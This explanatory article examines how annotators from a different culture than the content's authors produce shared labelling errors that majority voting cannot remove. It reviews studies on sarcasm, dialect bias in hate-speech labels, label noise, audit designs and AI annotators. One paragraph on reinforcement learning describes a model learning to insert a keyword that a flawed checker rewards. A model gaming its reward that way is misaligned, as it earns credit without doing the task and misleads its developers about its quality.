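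The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that real groups fall short because voters share evidence, language and concepts, so their mistakes coincide even if they never speak to one another. In the example, a second annotator errs on 16% of all posts but on 36% of those that the first one got wrong. As such a group grows, the majority's accuracy approaches the share of questions that individuals usually get right, plus half the share on which they are only guessing. That comes to 90% here, so the error settles at 10%.

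The damage therefore depends on whether annotators misread the difficult posts more than half the time. At an error rate of 40%, three votes would reduce the error to 35.2%, and enough votes would remove it. At 50%, voting would change nothing. Real rates could fall on either side of 50%. Only one of Joshi and colleagues' two linguists missed more than half of the sarcastic forum posts.

Instructions can turn scattered guesses into a shared error. The GoEmotions instructions were to choose "neutral" when in doubt, so annotators who did not recognise a joke all had reason to choose the same wrong label. Without that rule, they might have guessed different emotions, and no wrong label would have won. When there are many categories, a wrong label can also win with less than half of the votes.

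In *Jury Theorems*, a book chapter with the same title as the encyclopedia entry, Dietrich and Spiekermann give a reason to doubt that people stay worse than chance for long, which is that anyone who discovered this about their own judgments could reverse them. But an annotator would have to know which posts to reverse, and people often cannot tell, as when Egyptian annotators took Gulf Arabic for their own dialect.

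### What agreement measures miss

Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong. In the example they agree on 82% of the ordinary posts (0.9² + 0.1²) and 58% of the difficult ones (0.7² + 0.3²), or 79.6% overall. Two annotators from the careless pool would agree on only 73.1%. A requester who chose the pool with higher agreement would therefore get worse final labels.

The 58% agreement rate might warn the requester of a problem if the requester knew which posts to check. Even then, it would not reveal the most widely shared errors. If 90% of annotators misread the difficult posts, two annotators would agree on 82% of them, the same rate as on the ordinary posts.

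The same problem affects ratings on a scale. Each rating can be written as a sum:

rating = true value + shared error + individual error

Subtracting one annotator's rating from another's removes both the true value and the shared error, so the differences between annotators contain no trace of a mistake they all make. Averaging n ratings does not remove it either. If the individual errors are independent and average zero, the expected squared error of the average is

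(shared error)² + (variance of the individual errors) / n

Only the second term shrinks as n grows. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a related result for a model that learns from several imperfect sources of labels. They construct two situations in which the sources give identical answers, but the correct answers and the best way to weight the sources differ. A developer could not tell which situation applied, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

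### Test sets with the same errors

Developers commonly split one labelled dataset into training and test sets, so any shared error ends up in both. In the example, a model that reproduced the labels perfectly would score 100% on the test while being right about 89.6% of the posts. The developer would choose it over a model that labelled every post correctly, which would score 89.6%.

A model can't realistically reproduce the labels perfectly, because some of their errors are random. A good model would more likely learn whichever label annotators usually give to each kind of post. It would be right about every ordinary post and wrong about every difficult one, for an accuracy of 90%. Its test score would be 95.3% (0.9 × 97.2% + 0.1 × 78.4%), still well above the score of the model that makes no mistakes.

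According to Kucharski, the original GoEmotions model matched the dataset's final labels more closely than 87% of the individual annotators did. Kucharski attributes this to the model learning how the researchers combined the annotators' answers, which is a different skill from recognising what a writer felt.

Errors in test labels matter more as models improve. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a model decides which meaning of a word a sentence uses, such as whether "bank" means the side of a river or a lender. Older models made so many mistakes that a few wrong labels hardly affected the comparison. The best language models now score about 95%, so the remaining label errors can decide which one ranks first. A model that correctly answers a mislabelled item is "penalized for being right". Three lexicographers reviewed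 the suspicious items, and the team changed 211 labels and removed 56 items that had no good answer.

Philippov and colleagues also had language models relabel a standard training dataset, then retrained three older systems on it without changing their design. The systems improved by several points on test sets that had not been relabelled. This is good evidence that the old labels had limited the systems' performance, but the study does not link the labelling errors to annotators' culture.

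Ding, You and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Annotator Demographics on Sentiment Dataset Labeling*, examined how the choice of annotators affects test scores. They took 500 short YouTube clips of people talking from an existing dataset and had 886 people in the United States rate each speaker's attitude from very negative to very positive. Each clip received about 15 ratings. The team then took three models trained on the dataset's original labels and scored them against the new ratings, giving different weights to annotators of different ages and genders:

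| Labels used for scoring | MulT | MAG-BERT | MAG-XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 79.1% | 81.1% | 86.1% |
| New, weighted to be most like the original | 77.8% | 75.6% | 76.6% |
| New, weighted to match the US population | 77.0% | 75.6% | 75.4% |
| New, weighted to be least like the original | 72.9% | 71.5% | 72.9% |

MAG-XLNet led the older MulT by seven points on the original labels. On labels weighted to match the US population, MulT came first, but by only 1.6 points, or at most eight clips. The evidence that MAG-XLNet's large lead disappeared is therefore stronger than the evidence that MulT is better. Ding and colleagues suggest that the newer models had learned patterns specific to the original annotators.

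Demographics don't explain most of the fall in MAG-XLNet's score, which dropped 9.5 points even with the weighting closest to the original labels, probably in part because the new annotators had different training. Changing the mix of ages and genders lowered MulT's score by up to 4.9 points in a search for the most extreme mixes. The average effects were small. Gender, for instance, shifted ratings by 0.066 points on a scale from −3 to 3. *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender across NLP Tasks* (2022) found largely no significant differences between men's and women's labels on four other datasets.

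Ding and colleagues did not train a model on one group's labels, and everyone who rated the clips lived in the United States. Joshi and colleagues came closer to addressing the inverse WEIRD question, since their classifiers scored lower on American labels after training on Indian ones.

### When one group's posts need more local knowledge

A pool's blind spots may affect some people's posts much more than others'. Suppose 5% of one group's posts and 30% of another's need local knowledge. With the error rates from the worked example, three votes give:

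- First group: 0.95 × 2.8% + 0.05 × 78.4% = 6.6%
- Second group: 0.70 × 2.8% + 0.30 × 78.4% = 25.5%

A single annotator would mislabel 13% of the first group's posts and 28% of the second's. Voting therefore halves the error rate for the first group but barely lowers it for the second, so the second group's rate goes from about twice the first group's to almost four times. With very many annotators, the rates would approach 5% and 30%. If the second group wrote only one post in ten, the error rate across all posts would be 8.5% with three votes, and a developer who saw only that figure would not see the gap.

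In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) measured a similar inequality within American English. They studied two collections, of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets, that crowdsourced annotators had labelled for offensive, abusive and hateful language. A program estimated from each tweet's words how closely it resembled African American English. The closer the resemblance, the more often annotators had labelled the tweet offensive in the first collection (correlation 0.42) or abusive in the second (0.35). At least three people had labelled each tweet in the first collection, and five had labelled each tweet in the second, so multiple votes had not removed the pattern.

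The team trained a classifier on each collection and measured how often it flagged tweets that annotators had considered harmless. The first classifier wrongly flagged 46.3% of the harmless tweets in Black American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. Yet its overall accuracy was higher on Black American English, at 94.3% against 87.5%. Annotators had called more than three-quarters of that collection offensive, so a classifier could match most of their labels while still flagging far too many harmless tweets. The second classifier wrongly flagged 26.0% of the harmless tweets in Black American English and 4.5% of those in white-aligned English as abusive, though its accuracy was almost equal on the two dialects.

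These rates were calculated as if the annotators' labels were correct. If annotators had wrongly called a harmless tweet offensive, the classifier's flagging it did not count as a false alarm. The real rate of false alarms for Black American English was therefore probably even higher.

Sap and colleagues also found the bias when they ran the classifiers on tweets from outside the two collections. The classifiers labeled tweets in Black American English offensive or abusive more than twice as often. Among users who had reported their own race, tweets by African Americans were 1.5 times as likely to be labeled offensive. The researchers assumed that neither dialect is more toxic on average. They do not say where the original annotators lived, so the misreadings could have come from Americans, people abroad or both.

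In a further experiment, three separate groups on Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweet, one also saw its likely dialect, and one saw the author's likely race. About three-quarters of the annotators were white. For tweets in Black American English, the shares who answered "yes" were:

| Information shown with the tweet | Could offend anyone | Offends the annotator |
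|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Sap and colleagues report only a reduction in bias in this experiment, although Smart and colleagues write that the biases "completely disappeared". Knowing the dialect lowered the first figure by less than a quarter and had no statistically significant effect on whether annotators themselves found the tweets offensive. Some of the tweets may well have been offensive, so an unbiased figure would not necessarily be zero. Sap and colleagues give no matching figures for white-aligned tweets, so nobody can tell how much of the gap between the dialects remained.

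Besides a dialect label, the annotators received instructions explaining that certain words are harmless in Black American English, and the group that saw the author's race also had examples of such tweets marked as not toxic. Some of the improvement may have come from annotators following those instructions, whether or not they read the tweets differently.

### When models absorb label errors and when they learn them

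A model does not necessarily reproduce every mistake in its training labels. Training adjusts the model slightly in response to each example. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) explains that random errors push these adjustments in different directions, so their effects largely cancel out, while consistent errors all push the same way. To test this, the researchers changed some photo labels, always to the next category on the list. The image classifier tolerated a small share of these errors, but its accuracy collapsed at higher shares.

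Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared the two kinds of error directly. Their model sorts messages, such as by choosing which department should handle a complaint. They trained it on 2,818 examples, corrupted some of the labels, and tested it on 1,065 examples with unaltered labels. When none of the training labels were corrupted, it scored 86.9%.

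| Corrupted labels | Type of error | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Random | −0.2 |
| 20% | Random | −3.4 |
| 40% | Random | −8.7 |
| 20% | Always the same plausible wrong answer | −7.4 |

The 0.2-point drop was too small to distinguish from chance. Consistent errors did more than twice as much damage as random ones at the same rate. With consistent errors, a question about logging in might always be labeled as a password problem, much as a pool of annotators might always mistake friendly swearing for anger. Each result comes from a single training run, and language models wrote both the messages and the original labels. Unlike the random errors, the consistent ones fell on one wrong answer, and that answer was easy to confuse with the right one. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

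Even with consistent errors, about four in five labels in each category were correct. In the worked example, however, nearly four in five labels on the difficult posts are wrong, so a model that can recognise such posts is likely to learn the wrong answer for them.

Consistent errors can do more or less harm than random ones. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) compared models trained on medical images labelled by another AI model with models trained on the same share of random errors. On two collections, the AUC was 0.08 to 0.20 lower with the AI model's errors than with random ones. On a third, of chest X-rays, it was 0.027 to 0.044 higher. A possible reason is that a labeller who confuses two related conditions still gives the model some useful information, while a random label gives it none.

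A model can also correct for an error that affects every item equally. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) shifted the ratings used to train a reward model and found that the model's performance on clean data hardly changed, because it could adjust the thresholds between one rating and the next. Random errors did lower its performance. If annotators in one country were slightly stricter about everything, such adjustment might remove much of the difference. It would not help if they were stricter only about religion or misread only American jokes.

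Annotators' real mistakes fall between these artificial cases. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) objects that much research treats label errors as random, although some items are harder to label than others and some annotators are less reliable. It is therefore risky to assume that a dataset's size will compensate for its errors.

Large models have some protection against labelling errors, mainly scattered ones. *Shape of Thought* (2025) cites evidence that models learn consistent patterns before they fit individual exceptions. They can also memorise exceptions and still learn the pattern. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), models trained on arithmetic with some wrong answers quickly memorised those answers, yet later became much better at problems they had not seen. But a misreading shared by a whole pool of annotators is itself a consistent pattern, so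 models have less protection against it.

Knowledge from earlier training may help more. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers how a model that is right 60% of the time could reach 75% by learning from one that is right 70% of the time. It explores one possible explanation, that each model has learned things the other has not. A language model trained on a large amount of American text may likewise have learned that "traps" can mean shoulder muscles, and may keep that knowledge after training on labels from people who did not know it.

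A more capable model can also be better at learning annotators' mistakes. Li and Cai show that a model filters out errors it cannot represent and reproduces those it can. In one of their examples, two sets of labels both have an average squared error of 5, but the model trained on one has an error of 3 and the model trained on the other has an error of 6. Large language models might therefore learn misreadings that Joshi and colleagues' word-counting classifiers could not. Li and Cai's proof covers simpler models, so it does not establish how often this happens in practice.

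The risk is probably greatest in reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own answers and can learn to produce whatever earns a reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a paper on automatic checks of models' answers, gives a formula for random errors. If a checker rewards a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of correct ones, the useful signal is multiplied by 1 − a − b. With both at 10%, 80% of the signal remains, and the model still learns the right thing, but more slowly. If the checker instead rewards wrong answers that contain a particular keyword, the model can learn to use the keyword. Annotators who favour a formal word whether or not the answer is right would create the same incentive, and a chatbot can add a word to almost any answer.

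## Auditing a dataset for the mismatch and correcting it

Annotators who share a misreading agree with one another, so a requester cannot find the error by checking agreement within one country's pool. An audit needs annotators from both the labeling country and the country the content comes from. It also has to rule out other reasons the two groups might differ.

### What can be mistaken for culture

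Annotators in two countries may work for different pay, on different platforms and from different translations of the instructions. Any of these differences can produce a consistent gap between the two groups' labels.

| Possible cause | How it can look like culture | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and time pressure | The lower-paid group hurries and misses more jokes | Set comparable pay and deadlines, and record the time spent on each item |
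| Language skill | Annotators know the topic but not the idiom | Give both groups a language test without cultural references |
| Missing context | Locals guess the rest of the conversation more easily | Show half of each group the full conversation |
| Instructions | The examples are familiar to only one group | Use the same wording and screen layout in both countries |
| Individual variation | A few strict people make a country look strict | Recruit many people and allow for individual differences |

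The layout of a task can change the labels. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a course for survey researchers, describes an experiment with five designs of the same annotation task. Depending on the design, annotators marked 52% to 59% of the items as offensive and 27% to 34% as hate speech. A requester who used one design in India and another in the United States could mistake a seven-point effect of layout for a cultural difference. The order of the items also matters, because people tire and one judgement can influence the next. If Indian annotators always saw the American posts last, the effects of tiredness would look like unfamiliarity with America.

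Asking annotators to reconsider their own labels helps separate slips from settled opinions. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* describes a case study in which four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether one followed from the other, and explained each choice. Two months later they reviewed the labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. An annotator who rejects their own earlier answer probably made a slip. If they stand by it, the explanation may show what they knew or assumed. For the tweet about working on a sunny day, a requester would learn far more from the explanation "sun means heat" than from the label "not sarcastic".

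The four annotators differed widely in how often they rejected their own answers, while the choice of sentences made almost no difference. Four people are too few to generalize from, and the study did not compare countries.

### The crossed design

Saakyan and colleagues distinguish two ways of collecting labels from several countries. In a nested design, each country's annotators judge their own set of items, so a gap between countries may mean only that one set was harder. In a crossed design, annotators from every country judge the same items. To audit a dataset for cultural mismatch, the requester also needs items from both countries.

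Suppose American and Indian annotators label the same American and Indian texts for sarcasm, and the authors of the texts supply the correct answers. These scores are invented:

| | American text | Indian text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| American annotators | 90% | 78% | 84% |
| Indian annotators | 80% | 88% | 84% |

The averages show no general gap in skill between the Indian and American annotators. Annotators score 89% on average on text from their own country and 79% on text from the other, so matching annotators to content raises the average score by 10 points. A requester who tested only American text would see a ten-point gap and might wrongly conclude that the Indian annotators were less skilled.

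Now suppose the Indian annotators score 78% on Indian text instead of 88%. Their average falls to 79%, five points below the Americans'. Matching is now worth

(90 + 78) / 2 − (78 + 80) / 2 = 5 points

The gap on American text is still ten points, but only half of it comes from the mismatch. The other half is a general disadvantage that affects the Indian annotators on both kinds of text. On Indian text, their five-point advantage from knowing the culture cancels this disadvantage, and the two groups tie at 78%. Better pay, clearer instructions or more time might remove the general disadvantage without moving any work to the United States.

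This calculation assumes that knowing the culture helps both groups equally. That may be false, since many Indians watch American films and fewer Americans watch Indian ones. The Indian texts might also come from a region that the Indian annotators do not know. To check, an auditor could add items that need no local knowledge. If the Indian annotators also scored five points lower on those, a general difference between the groups would be the better explanation.

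Simple averages can mislead when annotators label different numbers of texts or a few people are unusually careless. A multilevel model, which estimates differences between groups and between individuals together, can allow for this:

log-odds of a correct label = baseline + annotator's country + text's country + match + individual annotator + individual text

"Match" applies only when the annotator and the text come from the same country. The last two terms account for differences in how careful annotators are and how difficult texts are. If we ignore those differences, a match in the first example multiplies the odds of a correct label by about 2.2.

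Saakyan and colleagues used models of this family but did not include a term for whether the annotator's culture matched the item's origin. The 5% of variation they attribute to culture therefore describes overall differences between annotators from different zones, not how much accuracy a requester loses by sending American posts abroad.

An audit also needs enough texts. Suppose the gap between the two groups varies from text to text with a standard deviation of 30 points. With 25 texts from each country, the 95% confidence interval around the ten-point benefit would run from about 2 to 18 points, even with unlimited annotators. With 100 texts from each country, it would run from about 6 to 14.

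For offensive posts, the same design shows where the groups differ, and the requester's chosen standard decides which labels are wrong.

### Context and training

If an audit finds that annotators lack the knowledge to interpret posts, the simplest remedy is to show them the conversation around each post. This helped non-native speakers detect sarcasm in Oprea and Magdy's experiment. In Sap and colleagues' test, giving annotators information about a writer's dialect changed some labels.

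The main drawback of showing annotators context is the added time. If a post takes ten seconds to label and its thread takes another twenty to read, the requester has to pay for three times as many hours. Local annotators need context too. Koch and colleagues' local annotators in India, Kenya and Nigeria saw only the YouTube comment they were judging, without the video's title or the surrounding discussion. In Nigeria, 18.9% of the comments that most annotators considered gender-related ended without a majority on whether the reference was negative, positive or neutral, compared with 3.1% in Kenya and 1.0% in India. A video title might have settled some of these cases.

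A mismatch can also arise when annotators see context that the model doesn't. An annotator who sees that "his traps hide the fucking sun" came from a bodybuilding forum can label it as admiration. If the developer then trains the model on the sentence alone, the model has to learn the label without the information that justified it. The developer should give annotators and the model the same context.

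Training can teach annotators things that apply to many posts, such as the friendly use of swear words. Annotators interviewed for *Annotator in the Loop* said that group training was essential and that the task took "a few rounds" to learn. Hearing how colleagues interpreted a comment helped them refine their own approach. Smart and colleagues also recommend discussions in which annotators work out what a label means. "Empathy", for example, can mean caring about someone or taking their perspective.

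This takes much more effort than sending annotators a PDF, which Eckman and colleagues describe as common practice. In *Annotator in the Loop*, understanding also kept developing during the work, so a requester may need to have the earliest labels redone.

Training can increase agreement without increasing accuracy. One annotator was glad that everyone ended up "more or less, on the same page", but a group can agree on a misreading. Eckman and colleagues recommend that annotators pass a test on items with known answers before they start. If the requester wrote those answers, the test measures agreement with the requester. Answers from the people who wrote the texts would make it a better test of understanding.

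### Sending some items to local annotators

American annotators usually cost more than Indian ones, so a requester may want to send them only the items that depend on American culture. Those items are hard to find. Joshi and colleagues' predictor, which used the words of a text, was barely better than guessing, but Saakyan and colleagues had somewhat more success with safety ratings.

They divided countries into four groups using two dimensions of the World Values Survey, traditional versus secular values and survival versus self-expression. They called an item culturally sensitive if it was more likely than not that a majority in exactly one group would find it unsafe. They modeled the share of a group that would find an item unsafe with a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution, where k of the group's n annotators had called it unsafe. This assumes that every share was equally likely before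 anyone rated the item.

One comment asked how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church would need "to wise up". Among annotators from countries that value self-expression, all five from traditional countries found it harmful, while none of the eight from secular countries did. The formula gives a probability of 1 − 0.5⁶, or 98.4%, that most people in the traditional group would find it harmful, and 0.5⁹, or 0.2%, for the secular group. If these were the only two groups, the probability that most people would find it harmful in the traditional group but not in the secular one would be 0.984 × 0.998, or about 98%.

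The method is less reliable with few annotators, and Saakyan and colleagues accepted as few as three per group. Suppose two groups hold identical, evenly divided opinions and each supplies three annotators. By the same formula, chance alone would make about 22% of items look culturally sensitive. Most of the datasets had more than three annotators per group, but chance probably still contributed to the estimate that 10% of items are sensitive. When Saakyan and colleagues raised the required probability from 50% to 70%, the share fell to about 3%.

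They then trained Google's Gemma to distinguish 485 sensitive comments from 485 that every group considered safe. It reached an F1 of 0.72 on comments left out of training. Flagging every comment as sensitive would have scored 0.67, so the improvement was modest.

Even so, such a model could save money. Suppose its precision and recall were both 0.72 on this balanced test, and a requester used it on 1,000 comments, of which 100 were sensitive and 900 safe. It would flag 72 of the sensitive comments and 252 of the safe ones. The requester would send those 324 comments to annotators from the relevant culture instead of all 1,000, but would miss 28 sensitive ones. A random 324 comments would include only about 32 sensitive ones.

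The requester has to start with a sample that annotators from several cultures have labelled. An ordinary toxicity detector may not be a good substitute, because training on plainly unsafe comments did not teach the models to recognise culturally sensitive ones. The work also has to reach people who know the culture, and it may not if annotators give false locations. Saakyan and colleagues prefer country of birth or longest residence to nationality, partly because people with several nationalities may report the one that pays best.

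### Mixed pools and separate labels

A requester who cannot predict which items need local knowledge could put local and foreign annotators in the same pool. Majority voting can waste the locals' knowledge, however. Take posts that outsiders misread 70% of the time, and suppose that locals misread them 10% of the time. With three independent votes, the majority is wrong this often:

| Annotators | Majority error |
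|---|---|
| Three outsiders | 78.4% |
| Two outsiders and one local | 53.2% |
| One outsider and two locals | 13.6% |
| Three locals | 2.8% |

A local annotator working alone would be wrong 10% of the time. Adding two outsiders and taking a vote makes the error rate more than five times as high, because the outsiders usually outvote the person who understands the post.

Weighting can partly correct the mismatch. Eckman and colleagues describe a pool that should contain equal numbers of two kinds of annotator but has six of one and three of the other. Counting each of the three twice restores the balance, but it adds no new opinions and doubles the effect of any peculiarities those three people have. Weighting also cannot supply the views of a group that is missing altogether.

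Local recruits also may not represent their whole country. Díaz and colleagues cite research suggesting that online crowds in the Global South contain too many educated young men from the upper levels of local society. A requester could add Indian annotators to a pool and still include few rural Indian women.

Perspectivism means keeping every annotator's label instead of reducing the labels for each item to one. If five annotators out of ten call a post offensive, a developer can then see whether the split follows nationality, with all the Indians and none of the Americans doing so. Koch and colleagues published their annotators' separate labels for this reason. Storing the labels costs almost nothing, but comparing countries requires several annotators from each one for every item.

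Perspectivism suits differences in norms better than gaps in knowledge. If an annotator does not know that "traps" are muscles, keeping the resulting label preserves an error alongside the correct reading. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* offers a way to decide between one answer and several, in which annotators judge whether one another's labels and explanations make sense. If these judgments vary mostly by item, everyone is probably looking for the same answer and finding some items hard. If they vary mostly by who is judging whom, the annotators may hold several settled interpretations.

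A shared misreading can still pass that test as a legitimate perspective, since annotators who miss the same reference may accept one another's explanations. Only the author or someone else who knows the reference can reveal the error. If every annotator lives in India, keeping all their labels will not produce an American reading.

### Disclosure and why requesters rarely plan for diversity

Developers often use datasets that somebody else built and cannot repeat the annotation, so they need to know who supplied the labels and under what conditions. Díaz and colleagues proposed CrowdWorkSheets, a framework of questions for a dataset's creators about the task, the choice of annotators, the platform, the analysis and the release. One question is whether the communities that a model will affect are represented among the annotators. Others cover the exact instructions, the pay and how individual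 answers became final labels.

The form requires little beyond good records, but the answers can be vague. In a hypothetical example from Díaz and colleagues, a team labels 20,000 English tweets for toxicity. The team reports choosing annotators who had experienced online harassment and balancing the sexes. It says only that annotators came from "multiple geographic regions" and leaves further details to the dataset itself. It also assumes that careless answers, including guesses about what the requester wants, are randomly distributed. Annotators may all make the same guess, so this assumption could hide an error that majority voting cannot remove.

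*The Problems with Proxies* (2024) points out that such forms usually rely on requesters for information, although annotators are better placed to describe how the labelling was done. A requester may sincerely report that the instructions were clear even though annotators spent days asking one another what they meant. Annotators could complete part of the form, provided the requester cannot punish them for criticism.

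The most useful disclosures for an inverse WEIRD audit would be where each text came from, the country where each annotator has lived longest, and each annotator's individual labels. Publishing these details can make people identifiable, especially when a dataset has only one annotator from a small country. Publishing broad regions instead of countries is safer, but it can hide the differences an audit is meant to find.

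Many requesters could not supply this information. In *A hunt for the Snark*, Kapania, Taylor and Wang surveyed 44 machine learning practitioners and interviewed 16 about the diversity of their annotators. Most understood that an annotator's background could affect the labels, but they rarely designed their projects to account for it.

Wang's 2023 summary of the study gives several reasons. Third-party platforms recruited the annotators, so practitioners often did not know who their annotators were, and privacy law made it harder to ask. Deadlines and budgets favoured large datasets and quick results, and some practitioners considered diversity irrelevant because they believed their tasks had objective answers. When practitioners chose annotators by background, they usually relied on language or location and seldom considered experience with the subject. Many treated disagreement as bias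 that better guidelines should remove.

The study is small and relies on participants' accounts of their own practice, so it cannot show how common these attitudes are across the industry. It does suggest that better advice alone will not change much. A team that never sees its annotators' countries cannot assign posts by country, and a vendor has little reason to collect that information unless the contract requires it. *How Data Workers Shape Datasets* (2025), based on interviews with annotators and observation of their work, reports that social biases can arise when clients' instructions do not address workers' backgrounds. Requesters already control the instructions, so they could start by stating there whose interpretation of a post they want.

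### AI models as annotators

Requesters could also replace some or all annotators with a language model. For content from wealthy countries, a model may understand the references better than a foreign annotator. In Li and colleagues' study, models came closer to American writers' own accounts of their emotions than other people did. Models appear to find it harder to read content from lower-income countries or predict how people there would judge it.

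*Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) tested 17 models on 5,000 Bangla comments from X, Facebook and YouTube. The models chose among six labels, including "offensive", "harassment" and "not hateful". The researchers changed only the identity in the prompt, for example from a male annotator to a female one, and checked whether the label changed. Models often gave inconsistent labels, and larger ones were not reliably better. GPT-4o Mini reached an F1 of only 42.4% with the identity of a politician.

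These results probably understate what current models can do, because the models tested date from early 2025 or before. The labels also overlap, so a model could recognise that a comment was hostile but be marked wrong for choosing "offensive" instead of "harassment".

Hasan and colleagues treated a label that changed with the annotator's identity as a sign of bias. But a requester who wants a model to represent several cultures needs its answers to change with identity, in the way that real people's answers do. Saakyan and colleagues tested whether four small models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, could predict if most annotators in each of the four cultural groups would call an item unsafe. On two datasets, the models did better than they would have by always answering "unsafe". They did not do so consistently on D3CODE, the only one of the three datasets with ratings from all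 four groups.

Models have had trouble with other cultural material too. Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation*, had seven models look for 121 features of rituals in 567 passages. The models struggled with features that human coders also disagreed on, but they did worse than people even on features the coders agreed on.

None of these studies tested whether a model labels American posts better than annotators in India do. Even if one does, Gemma's trouble with Indian sarcasm in Singh and colleagues' test suggests that replacing the annotators with a model could create the opposite mismatch, where the model misreads Indian posts.

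A small number of local labels can make automation more reliable. Koch and colleagues found that classifiers trained on labels from India, Kenya or Nigeria matched leading language models that had been given no examples, at a fraction of the cost. The classifiers performed much worse in another country, so a developer would need labels from each one.

Local labels are also necessary for checking a model. In *CULEMO* (2025), at least five native speakers per country labelled the emotions that each of 400 events would arouse. The Indian labels differed from those of the other countries. A developer who looked only at a model's average score could miss poor results for India.

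Many requesters have a model propose labels and ask people to correct them. Eckman and colleagues warn that this can cause automation bias, in which people accept suggestions too readily. They describe an experiment in which people checked figures that an AI had extracted from tables. Those figures are easy to verify, so the risk may be greater for a joke, where an annotator has less to check the suggestion against. Recording the person's label before showing the model's would keep the two judgements independent.

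Smart and colleagues oppose automating annotation, even to avoid the problems they identify. They describe their argument as "social and political", not technical, so it would still apply if models became more accurate. They want annotators treated as "full human beings" who do skilled work, and researchers to confront the inequality that makes so many people available for low-paid annotation. Replacing annotators with models would remove their income and leave that inequality in place.

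This is a good reason not to present automation as a benefit to annotators, but a weaker reason to keep every existing task, since Smart and colleagues call current practice exploitative. Moderators who spend their days looking at violent images might welcome automation if they had other work. The objection is strongest where a company uses a model to avoid asking the affected people, because the company then decides both what the labels mean and who may challenge them.

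### Hiring only in the content's country

A requester could avoid much of the mismatch by having only Americans label American content. Annotators elsewhere would pay for this in lost work. A dataset the size of GoEmotions, with 58,000 comments, three labels for each and 15 seconds per label, represents 725 hours of work, or about 18 forty-hour weeks. At the hourly rates GIZ cites, taken here as $15 in the United States and $2 in Kenya, the choices would look like this:

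| Who labels the comments | Cost to the requester | Income for annotators abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators abroad | $1,450 | $1,450 |
| Americans label 32%, annotators abroad the rest | $4,466 | $986 |
| Americans | $10,875 | $0 |

The middle row uses the share of comments that the hypothetical routing model flagged. Moving only those comments preserves about two-thirds of the income abroad and costs less than half as much as moving everything. These figures leave out platform fees and the cost of building the model. Without a reliable count of annotators, nobody can estimate the loss across the industry.

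Losing some tasks can also reduce what annotators earn per hour from the rest. Díaz and colleagues cite a study in which unpaid activities, such as looking for tasks, reduced median earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk from $3.76 to $2.83 an hour. People with fewer tasks open to them would probably spend more time searching. They would also have more reason to hide their location, which would undermine the policy.

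Correcting the mismatch may bring only a small gain in accuracy for some tasks. In Li and colleagues' study, which did not compare countries, annotators who resembled the writers identified their emotions only slightly better than other annotators did. The benefit is probably close to zero for outlining lorries or checking computer code.

Outsiders' views are useful in their own right when people around the world will use the model. An Indian annotator may misjudge whether an American was joking but can say how the joke would strike readers in India. Outsiders can also notice a prejudice that local annotators share, as when Australians and Britons considered a remark about Malays hateful and Singaporeans did not. A requester could ask Americans what the author meant and ask people in each country where the model will be used how they would react. This would give both groups paid work without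 making either guess the other's answer.
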